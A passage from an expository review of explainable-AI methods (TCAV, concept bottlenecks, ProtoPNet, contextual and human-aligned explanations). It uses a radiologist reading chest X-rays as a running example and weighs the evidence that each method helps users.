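Adding the marked moments seems to have cancelled the benefit of the recordings and cues. Zhang and Lim suspect information overload, the same explanation Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave for their eight-feature model. Participants who received everything still rated it helpful.

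The result is better evidence about recognising emotions than about understanding RexNet. The researchers used only recordings that RexNet had classified correctly, so anyone who recognised the emotion also predicted its output. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, listening to a sample of each and giving the highest rating to the best match. This is a sensible way to identify an emotion, but it requires no knowledge of the network. The researchers also did not test what happens when a relatable explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

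### Testing a network for a concept

RexNet's users are limited to six cues that its designers chose. Kim and colleagues let the user choose the concept. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), measures how sensitive an existing network is to a concept such as "striped", even if nobody used that label in training. To test for fluid in the lung, a radiologist would proceed like this:

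1. She collects X-rays that show fluid, along with a set of random X-rays. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept were enough in one of their tests.
2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the numbers that the units of one layer produce for each picture.
3. The program finds a flat boundary that separates the two sets of numbers as well as possible. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the examples with fluid, is the concept activation vector.
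4. For each X-ray in the class "pneumonia", the program calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the pneumonia score.

The calculation in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's numbers for the image x, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes as each number increases, and v is the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. S is positive, so a little more "fluid" would raise the pneumonia score.

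The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S is above zero. If the concept raises the output on 150 of 200 pneumonia images, the score is 150/200 = 0.75. The program will also find a vector for a random set of pictures, and that meaningless vector can get a high score by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures in the comparison set. They accept the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The score also ignores the size of each effect, so a concept that raises the output only slightly on those 150 images still gets 0.75.

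To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on pictures with captions written in them, some of which were wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the words. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. The researchers also showed saliency maps for these networks to 50 people, who correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers did not ask a comparable group to interpret TCAV scores, so the experiment is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for TCAV's usefulness to lay people.

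Kim and colleagues also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw the results said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight for mild cases. This is a promising example of a relatable explanation, since it used terms she knew and gave her some insight into the network's mistakes.

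TCAV can test only for concepts that someone thinks of. A radiologist who suspected the corner marker could collect X-rays that show it, but if they all came from Mount Sinai, they would share many other traces of that hospital. The vector might then represent the hospital instead of the marker. Kim and colleagues give a milder example. They made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the three closest matches were pinstripes. The vector apparently represented suits or ties.

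### Building the concepts in

A designer can instead make the network use familiar concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the label from that list alone. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the label. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applies this design to grading arthritis from knee X-rays and identifying 200 species of birds, and reports accuracy competitive with other networks.

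The main attraction is that a user can correct a concept. In an invented model for chest X-rays, the second stage uses these formulas:

pneumonia = 2 × patch in one lobe + fluid  
heart failure = 2 × enlarged heart + fluid

For one image, the first stage gives 0.6 for the patch, 0.1 for the enlarged heart and 0.9 for fluid. The pneumonia score is then 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, and the heart failure score is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The radiologist asks why the model didn't choose heart failure. Fluid adds 0.9 to both scores, so it doesn't explain the difference. The model chose pneumonia because it found a patch but hardly any enlargement of the heart. The radiologist can see that the heart is enlarged, so she changes that value from 0.1 to 1. The program recalculates the second stage, the heart failure score rises to 2.9, and the diagnosis changes to heart failure.

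The correction works only if the list contains the right concepts and the first stage has learned to detect what their names describe. For the knee task, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses ten concepts that can help doctors judge arthritis, with labels for each patient's X-ray. The bird data have 112 concepts, with the same values for every training photograph of a species. A bird whose wings are hidden would therefore still have a label for wing colour. A network could get that label right by recognising the species from its head, without learning to detect wing colour.

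The same could happen with a chest X-ray. If patients at one hospital have fluid in their lungs more often, the first stage can use the corner marker to predict "fluid". The radiologist would see a familiar word with a high score, but nothing to show that the score came from the marker.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

Compiling the list of concepts and labeling the images is a lot of work for a thousand classes. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates this for existing image classifiers. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill. A second program searches photographs of the class for each attribute and discards those that appear too rarely or cover too little of the object. ConEx then makes a concept vector from the remaining image segments and maps where each concept appears and how much it contributes to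 the label.

Elisha and colleagues tested the concepts on 58 people. Participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates, each with a set of example images. They answered correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, two older methods. Participants could choose up to three candidates or none, so the rate for guessing is not simply 20%. They also found about 70% of ConEx's concepts recognisable, compared with 50% for ACE and 62% for MCD.

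This is good evidence that people can tell what the explanations refer to, a minimum requirement for relatability, but it doesn't show that they can predict the classifier's output or make better decisions.

ConEx also has an advantage when testing whether people recognise its concepts, because the concepts start out as words. Elisha and colleagues hope that using concepts people recognise will reduce the influence of accidental patterns in the data. This could be a drawback for the radiologist, because a language model that lists the visible signs of pneumonia is unlikely to include a metal token, and a filter that favours parts of the lung might remove the token even if it were listed.

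### Features without names

All these methods translate a network's calculations into human vocabulary, but a network may use features that people have no word for. Kim and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that such a translation may not explain everything a model does. If much of a network's skill depends on unnamed features, relatable explanations will leave out whatever lets it outperform its users.

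One reply is that people can learn new concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. The paper argues that most interpretability research has tried to force what machines know into concepts that people already have, with limited success. Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is also a co-author.

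The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for vectors that each correspond to a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. They kept a vector only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn from it. They chose chess positions to illustrate each plan. In one of these, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

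Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again. All four then found more of the moves AlphaZero would choose. Schut and colleagues did not name the concepts and relied on the players to generalise from examples. They note that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles, so the grandmasters were probably building on ideas they already knew more than replacing them.

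The study shows that a few exceptional learners can acquire some of a network's concepts. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because the researchers had already discarded those that another program couldn't learn. A busy radiologist may also have less patience than a grandmaster, and in the experiment by Lage and colleagues, even simple new concepts slowed readers down.

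Chess players can also check a new idea more easily than doctors can. A grandmaster can play out AlphaZero's plan and see whether it leads to a better position. If radiologists learned from a network to notice an unfamiliar pattern in the lungs, they would need results from many patients at several hospitals to tell whether it was a new sign of pneumonia or another trace of where the X-ray was taken.

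## Explanations tied to the case and its setting

To judge how far to trust a network's pneumonia score, a radiologist needs to know which hospital took the X-ray, whether the patient has a fever, and how often the network has been right about similar patients, as well as how the lungs look. Some researchers hold that a reason informs or persuades people only when it connects to facts like these. The Field Guide's third quality is a connection either to "contextual information about the choice" or to the user's own past experience. Researchers have worked far more on the first than on the second.

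### Why a reason needs a setting

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue on philosophical grounds that explanation depends on context. They imagine someone asking why a car is red. One could answer that it reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres, or that the dealer had no cars in other colours. The first answer suits a physics lesson, and the second suits a friend who knows that the owner usually prefers other colours. Both may be good reasons, but whether either works as an explanation depends on what the questioner already believes and what she wants to do with the answer.

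Besold and Uckelman set three conditions for a practical explanation. It must be relevant to the purpose of the question, enable its recipient to act in a more informed way, and at least approximate the truth. They defend accepting approximate truth with the history of physics, in which successive models of the atom had increasing explanatory power even though later models replaced earlier ones. They reject the view, which they find in the philosopher Nozick, that whether one fact explains another doesn't depend on who is asking.

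The first two conditions are a strong argument for context. The third is riskier in software because a radiologist who reads a simplified explanation usually can't tell where it differs from what the network does, whereas physicists can find out where an old model of the atom fails.

Researchers have looked for context in general knowledge, earlier cases, clinical guidelines and records, and the experience of colleagues.

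### General knowledge

Doran and colleagues worried that people with different backgrounds would draw different explanations from the same words or pictures. They proposed a reasoning engine that would make the connections for the reader, but did not build or test it. If a network output the symbols "enlarged heart" and "fluid", the engine would look them up in a knowledge base, find that a failing heart can cause fluid to collect in the lungs, and deduce how the two findings support a diagnosis of heart failure.

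Sarker, Xie and colleagues tried out part of the idea the same year in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017). Doran and Ning Xie, who co-wrote the Field Guide, worked on the paper. Its background knowledge came from SUMO, a public ontology, or structured list of about 25,000 terms and the relations between them. Such knowledge can make an explanation shorter. Suppose that under one rule a picture with an oak and a bench shows a park, and under another a picture with a maple and a bench does too. A program that has oaks and maples listed as trees can replace both with a single rule about a tree and a bench.

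For their first test, the researchers took three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor warehouses, each with a list of the objects in it. They linked the objects to SUMO, and a program called DL-Learner searched for short descriptions that fitted all the outdoor pictures and none of the indoor ones, returning ten. Some were sensible, such as "contains a building" and "contains no ceiling". Another was "contains a self-connected object", SUMO's term for anything that doesn't consist of separate parts. This was correct, because a road is such an object in SUMO, but most readers would learn nothing from it.

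Other tests showed how much the explanations depended on the ontology and the object lists. "Furniture" couldn't separate workrooms from warehouses because SUMO doesn't classify a shelf as furniture. For pictures of markets, the program's description was "contains a sentient agent". One warehouse picture also showed a man driving a forklift, but its object list omitted him. Sarker and colleagues suggest that someone reading such an explanation could notice the omission and correct the system.

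In these tests, the researchers treated the dataset's labels as a neural network's output rather than running a network, and they did not test the explanations on users. Six pictures are also too few to rule out chance matches. A property that each picture had a 50% chance of having would separate the two groups perfectly one time in 64, and the program had thousands of terms to choose from. Like TCAV, the method would miss anything that nobody had listed. Sarker and colleagues also planned to explain the units inside a network, which *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) addresses.

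### Comparison with past cases

Doctors often explain a diagnosis by comparing a patient with earlier ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built this kind of comparison into a network called ProtoPNet. Rudin is one of the authors, and ProtoPNet is an example of the built-in interpretability she recommends for images. The comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the label, so nobody has to add them afterwards. To identify a bird, ProtoPNet works as follows:

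1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each square.
2. The program compares every square with stored prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a real training photograph, such as a sparrow's head.
3. For each prototype, the program keeps only the score of the square that matches it best.
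4. The program multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The score in step 3 is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d² is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε (epsilon) is a small number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε is 0.0001 and the logarithm is natural, a squared distance of 1 gives log(2 / 1.0001), or about 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1 / 0.1001), or about 2.40. An exact match scores about 9.21. Very close matches therefore score much higher than loose ones.

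In one example from the ProtoPNet paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A user can look at the matching patches and see what the network compared. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six networks. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version of the same network, and it was more accurate on two of them. They did not test whether its explanations helped people.

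Later work has questioned how these matches should be interpreted. The score measures the distance between lists of numbers, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) disputes the assumption that two patches with similar numbers will also look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) found that images can match the same prototype for different reasons, and adds an explanation of which visual characteristics mattered to each match. According to a review, *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), noise and JPEG compression artifacts can corrupt the scores.

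If a version of ProtoPNet for X-rays matched the metal marker in the corner to a marker in a stored image, the radiologist would see the two markers side by side and know that something was wrong. But if two hospitals compressed their images differently, the network might match two patches of lung because of the compression. The radiologist, seeing only the two patches, would probably assume that the network had compared signs of disease.

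### Clinical context

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, asked ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto what they would need from an explanation. The interviewers described an imaginary tool to each of them. For the six who worked in intensive care, the tool warned of a cardiac arrest that the clinician hadn't suspected. For the four in the emergency department, it classified a patient who seemed generally well as high-risk.

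The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had produced the prediction and what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it underperformed.

Clinicians were less enthusiastic about similar cases. They thought these could help with a diagnosis but did not want them in intensive care or emergencies, where time is short. They also pointed out that two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes, so a designer has to decide what "similar" means. Some wanted to know how similar patients had been treated and how the treatment had turned out. They would not learn this from ProtoPNet's prototypes, since a matching image shows why the network chose a label but not what a doctor should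 do next.

Context can also be unnecessary. Intensive-care staff usually know why a patient is there, and an alert is little use if the patient is already on the way to surgery. Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that explanations are less important if they do not affect clinicians' work, even when they help clinicians understand the model.

These interviews can help designers decide what to try, but the sample was small, most of the clinicians already knew a fair amount about machine learning, and nobody used a working tool. People may also ask for explanations that don't help them. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment, for example, gave high ratings to explanations that hardly improved their predictions.

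Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023), in *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, did build a working system. It predicts whether a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within about a year. A dashboard then adds three kinds of context:

- **The patient:** the treatments that guidelines usually recommend for someone with this history.
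- **The prediction:** how a high risk of kidney disease should affect the doctor's decisions.
- **The explanation:** the medical significance of the features that contributed most to the score.

To supply this context, language models searched the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for answers to 175 questions of five types. The researchers expected the system to be most useful to primary-care doctors with fewer years of experience, who are less likely to know the answers already.

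Four medical experts examined the results for 20 typical patients and found the added context valuable. The researchers analysed the themes of the panel's discussions, which is a reasonable way to learn what experts appreciate and what they find lacking, but it can't establish whether doctors who use the dashboard treat patients better.

The risk model used only diagnoses, age group and sex. One of the paper's sample questions is what the patient's A1C, a measure of average blood sugar, was at the time of the prediction. A doctor has good reason to ask, but neither the A1C value nor the guidelines influenced the score. Chari and colleagues intended this, since they wanted sources that the model had not already used.

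### How colleagues used the advice

In 2021, Ehsan and colleagues proposed that a system should also show how other people in the organisation have responded to its advice, which they called social transparency. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes this as attaching a note to an output about who did what, when and why. Their example came from sales, but a note in a hospital might read, "Dr Osei overruled a pneumonia score on 3 March because the X-ray came from another hospital." The designer can add these notes without changing the model or being able to see inside it.

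*Explainable AI Reloaded* argues that this context can help people make better and more actionable decisions. The radiologist might notice the problem with images from elsewhere after reading several notes like Dr Osei's, even though no one had examined the network's calculations. The notes would be better evidence if they also recorded what the patient turned out to have, since a colleague who disagreed with the network may have been wrong.

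### The user's own experience

None of these approaches draws on what the individual user has seen. ProtoPNet's prototypes come from its training data, and a radiologist may never have met any of those patients. A guideline is the same for every reader, and Dr Osei's note records his own experience rather than the radiologist's.

A system would need access to the radiologist's past cases to show her a similar one. It might search them for similar images much as ProtoPNet compares patches, and similarity would be just as difficult to define. She might also give too much weight to one patient she remembers well. The comparison would help her think about the patient, but it would explain the score only if the network also used it to calculate that score.

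Besold and Uckelman think no one can decide for another person whether a reason explains something, because each person's knowledge is private. This is an argument for trying to personalize explanations, and a record of past cases would give the system at least some information about what the user knows. But when Buçinca and colleagues compared recommendations with people's own answers, they found that a more personal explanation is not necessarily better.

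Experience with the tool also matters. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that familiar measures of accuracy were important when clinicians first adopted a tool, but whether they kept using it depended on its repeated success with their own patients. All ten clinicians wanted to develop "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". An explanation of one prediction can't replace that experience, but a hospital could help radiologists gain it by showing each of them how the network's past scores for her patients compared with their final diagnoses.

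### Context the network never used

The main objection to adding context is that the network may not have used it. Suppose a system shows the pneumonia score of 0.82 next to the sentence "The patient has a fever, which is consistent with pneumonia." The sentence may be true and relevant, but if the network received only the X-ray, it did not use the fever to calculate the score. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation would be plausible but not faithful.

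The radiologist also needs to know what information the network used in order to weigh the evidence. Suppose 0.82 is a reliable probability, which corresponds to odds of about 4.6 to 1, and fever is twice as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, whatever their X-rays look like. If the network's input didn't include the patient's fever, she should double the odds to about 9.1 to 1, a probability of 0.90. If it did, the score already accounts for the fever, and she shouldn't count it again.

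A designer can answer much of the objection by stating where each piece of information comes from, for example that the network used only the image and that the fever comes from the patient's record. This would also tell clinicians what information the model lacked, as they requested. Accurate sourcing is harder to ensure when a language model writes the explanation, because it may present everything in its input as a reason for the prediction.

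Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested a closely related problem. His model predicts whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. It was trained on several kinds of data, but many patients lack some of the costly tests, such as a brain scan for amyloid protein. Kamalov took 307 people with complete data, hid every combination of four such tests, and recorded the model's predictions and explanations. He then restored the hidden results to see what difference they made.

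The first fault appeared before any language model was involved. A standard method divides the credit for a prediction among the tests, and it often gave credit to tests the model had not seen. Kamalov measured this as

phantom share = credit for missing tests / credit for all inputs

with minus signs ignored. Suppose memory tests add 0.20 to a patient's risk, an MRI scan adds 0.10, a missing amyloid scan subtracts 0.10, and nothing else contributes. The phantom share is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Across five ways of handling missing data, the average share was 12 to 23%, and it reached 28 to 45% when all four tests were missing.

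This happens because the program has to fill in a missing result, for example with the average for other patients, and the method treats the substitute like any other input. Some of this credit may be deserved. Doctors don't order tests at random, so the absence of a test can itself be informative, and Kamalov could not separate this effect from the effect of the substituted values.

He then had four language models turn the scores into 51,200 short reports for doctors. A program divided each report into claims and checked them against the prediction model. To check a claim that an amyloid scan would change the assessment, for instance, the program restored the scan and tested whether the predicted risk changed by at least 10 percentage points. The table gives results for three smaller, openly available models combined and for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model.

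| Instructions for writing the report | Missing tests acknowledged, open models | Correct about the value of a missing test, open models | Correct about the value of a missing test, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of which tests were missing | 48% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Template with fixed fields | 85% | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back for revision | 84% | 69% | 99.9% |

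Naming the missing tests made the open models far more likely to acknowledge them. The share of their claims that cited a missing test as evidence also fell from about 2% to 0.1%. This supports labelling sources, since a simple statement of the data the prediction model lacked prevented most false citations.

The same instruction did not help the language models judge which test was worth ordering. Their input didn't show how a new result would affect the prediction, so they guessed. The open models usually wrote that a missing test would change the assessment, while Sonnet 5.5 usually wrote that it wouldn't. Kamalov recommends running the prediction model again with possible results for the missing test, or leaving such advice out.

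The checking program had a serious weakness of its own. When a physician reviewed annotations of 50 reports by the open models, 27 reports contained a claim that misstated a fact about the patient or got the direction of an effect wrong, such as describing a feature as raising the risk when it had lowered it. The program flagged none of them, because it failed to recognise most claims of this kind. A claim-by-claim check therefore protects a doctor only from the errors it can find. (The physician was confirming annotations that another language model had drafted, which is weaker evidence than an independent review.)

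Kamalov's study is indirect evidence about clinical guidelines or colleagues' notes, because he tested missing medical results rather than outside knowledge. The reports for his main comparison described only 40 people, each many times. He judged every claim by what the prediction model would do, so a report could pass the check and still give bad medical advice if the model was wrong.

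## Explanations that follow a person's line of thought

A radiologist may know what evidence a network used but not see how that evidence leads to a diagnosis. When she reads an X-ray herself, she might judge the size of the heart, look for cloudy areas in the lungs, and then choose between pneumonia and heart failure. The Field Guide's fourth quality requires a rationale that follows the steps the user would take.

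The best argument for explanations that follow a person's line of thought is that people can check only reasoning they can retrace. If an explanation lists the heart as normal and the radiologist sees that it is enlarged, she knows where she disagrees and can look at that part of the image again. She can't do this with the network's calculations, because its layers don't correspond to steps she would take. She also has to defend the diagnosis to patients and colleagues, which is difficult if she can't follow the reasoning herself.

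In the first preprint of the Field Guide, Ras and colleagues linked this kind of agreement to confidence. In one of their examples, a saliency map reassures a user that the network relies on the parts of an image she would look at herself. They added that she must see the network's wrong decisions as well as its right ones to learn when to doubt it.

Researchers have tried to achieve this agreement by training networks on reasons that people wrote or spoke, and to measure it by comparing explanations with people's own. Most collected people's reasons for a conclusion but paid little attention to the order of the steps, so they have tested a weaker quality than the one the Field Guide describes.

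### Training on people's sentences

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, distinguished introspection from justification. If a network labelled a bird a western grebe, an introspective explanation might mention which of the network's filters were active, while a justification might mention the bird's red eyes. They chose justification because they thought it would be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

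One system used a network to recognise 200 species of birds and a second network to write a sentence about the photograph and the predicted species. Training rewarded the second network for matching sentences written by people, and also for sentences from which a third network could identify the species. The latter reward favoured distinctive features, such as a red eye, over features that many birds share.

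The people who wrote the training sentences described the birds but did not explain how they would identify them, so the system learned what people mention about a bird, which may differ from how they recognise it. Two experienced bird-watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system had an average rank of 2.78, while a version given the species name but not the photograph averaged 2.92. When the researchers supplied the wrong species name, the full system sometimes mentioned colours that were not in the picture. A similar system for X-rays might mention a cloudy patch because the label was "pneumonia", even if the X-ray showed no such patch.

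In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected written explanations from online workers for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed. Workers highlighted the words that mattered and then explained the relation, in this case by pointing out that someone holding a stick is using their hands.

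Camburu and colleagues trained networks on these explanations in two ways. In the first design, a single network chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. It chose the right label 84.0% of the time, about the same as without explanations, but the researchers judged only 35% of its explanations correct in a sample of 80 correctly labelled pairs. In the second design, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network chose the label from that text alone. The best version chose the right label 81.7% of the time, and the researchers judged 64% of a sample of 100 explanations correct.

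In the second design, the explanation affects the decision, because the network that chooses the label sees nothing else. This is a clear advantage over an explanation added afterwards. But a network could identify the correct label from a human-written explanation 97% of the time, so the wording usually reveals the label. The network that writes the explanation might therefore choose a label on some other basis and then produce text to match.

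Judging such explanations is also slow. Camburu and colleagues tried scoring them automatically by similarity of wording, but the network's sentences matched the workers' about as closely as the workers' matched one another's. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers who use this dataset for evaluation therefore compare 50 to 100 randomly chosen explanations by hand.

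*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about scenes from films. A system chooses one of four answers and then one of four rationales, all written by people. Given the correct answer, the paper's best system chose the right rationale 67.3% of the time, compared with 93% for humans. A language model without access to the image scored 64.5%, so a system can often find the right rationale just by matching it to the words of the question and answer.

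*Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) also criticises the original system because the part that chooses a rationale always works from the correct answer, even if the part that answers questions would have chosen a different one. A high score therefore shows that the system can recognise a good reason for a correct answer, but not that it can give the reason for its own answer.

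### Reasons a player might give

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed explaining a machine's behaviour as if a person had done the same thing, without requiring the explanation to describe the machine's decision process. They argued that people often lack access to their own reasons and invent plausible ones when asked, but we still accept these as some insight into each other's minds. They also expected such explanations to be quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand, and suggested adding other methods when someone needs a more accurate account.

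They tried this on *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river full of logs. For a later version, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, asked 60 people to play the game, which paused after each move so that they could explain it aloud. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explained moves to train a network of a type common in machine translation. The network translated each move, along with the positions of the frog and the obstacles, into a sentence such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log."

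In the 2017 study, 53 participants imagined that they depended on robots to fetch their food and watched three robots perform identically. They were more satisfied with the robot that gave human-like reasons than with the one that only announced its moves or the one that displayed numbers. In 2019, another 128 people rated the generated reasons above randomly chosen human ones on confidence, understandability and two other measures, but below the best human ones.

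The participants' comments in 2019 only partly support the link Ras and colleagues drew between agreement and confidence. Some people judged how understandable a reason was by whether they would have given the same one, but when they explained their confidence, they mentioned other things, such as whether the reason described the situation accurately and showed planning. People may find a familiar reason easy to understand without concluding that the player is competent.

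Another 65 people compared two versions of the generator. One received only a 7 by 7 window around the frog, while the other received the whole board and tended to produce longer reasons with more planning. On confidence, 48 people preferred the whole-board version and 15 preferred the window version. However, the researchers had found that a program could learn to play well from a limited window. If such a program were choosing the moves, the preferred reasons could refer to parts of the board outside its input.

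Human players, not a program, chose the moves in the 2019 studies, and the researchers generated explanations for them. The ratings are good evidence that people find these explanations convincing, but they can't show whether the explanations help anyone understand a machine's decisions.

### Measuring agreement on an X-ray

A researcher can also leave the explanation as it is and measure how closely it matches a person's reasons. For images, a common method is to ask someone to outline the areas she considers important and compare them with a saliency map. The overlap score is

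overlap = cells marked by both / cells marked by either

Suppose an X-ray is divided into small cells. The radiologist outlines 100 of them and the explanation highlights 80, including 60 of hers. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 cells, so the overlap score is 60/120, or 0.5. An explanation that highlights only the hospital's metal marker shares no cells with her outline and scores 0.

The score depends on the size of the marked areas as well as their position. If an explanation marks just ten cells, all inside her outline, it scores 10/100, or 0.1, although she would agree with every cell. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) instead uses cosine similarity, which for maps like these divides the number of shared cells by the square root of the product of the two areas. The explanation with 80 cells would then score 60/√(100 × 80), or about 0.67.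 So an overlap of 0.5 in one study and a similarity of 0.67 in another may describe the same amount of agreement.

Either score also needs a human standard, and people don't all mark the same areas. Yang and colleagues averaged the outlines that many participants drew around objects in photographs. They excluded people whose outlines were far from the average, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention. This removed 95 of 160 participants in one group. Such exclusions may be reasonable for everyday objects, but a radiologist who differs from her colleagues may have noticed something they missed.

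### Agreement between language models and people

Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, measured agreement for text. They used the same kind of task as Camburu and colleagues, but with sentences that people had written to fool a language model. Whenever the model gave a wrong answer, the writer explained why the intended answer was correct and why the model might have missed it. Prasad and colleagues then tested eight models as follows:

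1. They took examples that a model got wrong and used a method called integrated gradients to score how strongly each word had affected its output.
2. They identified the words that the writer's explanation treated as important. A program did this by looking for words that the explanation repeated, and for 60 examples three of the authors also marked words by hand.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, then subtracted the correlation they got when they used an explanation of a different example. This removed agreement that had nothing to do with the particular explanation.

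Agreement with the words marked by hand ranged from 0.39 for the model BERT-base to 0.04 for a simple model that ignores word order. A perfect match would be close to 1, so even the best result was modest. Six of the models were transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. The three smaller transformers averaged 0.34 and their larger versions 0.23, although the larger ones were more accurate.

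Accuracy did not reliably predict agreement. When the authors marked the words by hand, the correlation between the two across all eight models was 0.42, but this was entirely due to the simple model, which did badly on both. Without it, the correlation was −0.04. Agreement did rise with accuracy (0.39) in one case, when the program identified the important words in all the examples that each model got wrong. Agreement had no clear relation to accuracy on a separate test designed to catch models that rely on crude shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains the same words.

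Given these results, we can't safely assume that a more accurate model relies on the words a person would expect. But Prasad and colleagues measured agreement only on wrong answers, so the models might have relied more on the expected words when they were right. The writers were also explaining the errors of the model they had fooled, which may not have been one of the eight. The program's choice of important words correlated only weakly (0.24) with the authors' choice. All eight models are far smaller than current chatbots, so the difference between large and small versions may not extend to chatbots.

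### What disagreement can reveal

High agreement makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful. Software that outlined cloudy areas in the lungs without using the pneumonia network could easily get an overlap of 0.5 with the radiologist, even if the network relied on the metal marker.

Camburu's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) raises the same concern about written explanations. She found that a network trained on e-SNLI could produce explanations that contradicted each other, for example that there is a dog in an image and that there isn't. Either the explanations were unfaithful or the network had learned a flawed way of deciding. A user who read only one of the explanations might never notice the contradiction.

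Supporters can reply that comparison with human reasons is still useful because a mismatch alerts the user to a decision made on odd grounds. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In their theory, people expect an AI to make the same decision they would, and then compare its saliency map with the one they would draw themselves. Their formula is, in simplified form,

new belief ∝ old belief × e^(−λ(1 − similarity))

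The belief is how likely the person thinks it is that the network chose a particular label. The similarity measures how closely the network's map matches the person's own map for that label, and λ (lambda) sets how quickly her belief falls as the maps diverge. The ∝ means that the results for all the labels are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the radiologist thinks there is an 80% chance that the network chose heart failure and a 20% chance that it chose pneumonia. The saliency map marks one lobe of a lung. It has a similarity of 0.9 to the map she would draw for pneumonia and 0.3 to her map for heart failure. If λ is 3, the result is 0.2 × e^(−0.3), or about 0.148, for pneumonia and 0.8 × e^(−2.1), or about 0.098, for heart failure. Her belief that the network chose pneumonia rises from 20% to 0.148/(0.148 + 0.098), or about 60%.

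Now suppose the map highlights only the metal marker. Its similarity to both of her maps is 0, so the formula multiplies both beliefs by the same number and leaves them at 80% and 20%. She can see that the network is relying on something strange, but the map doesn't help her work out the network's diagnosis.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs, 59 of which an image classifier had labelled wrongly. Participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. Without saliency maps, they picked the correct label 73% of the time, which fits the idea that they expected the classifier to agree with them. Maps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong and about three points less accurate when it was right. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with participants' guesses and matched them better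 than participants' beliefs without the maps did.

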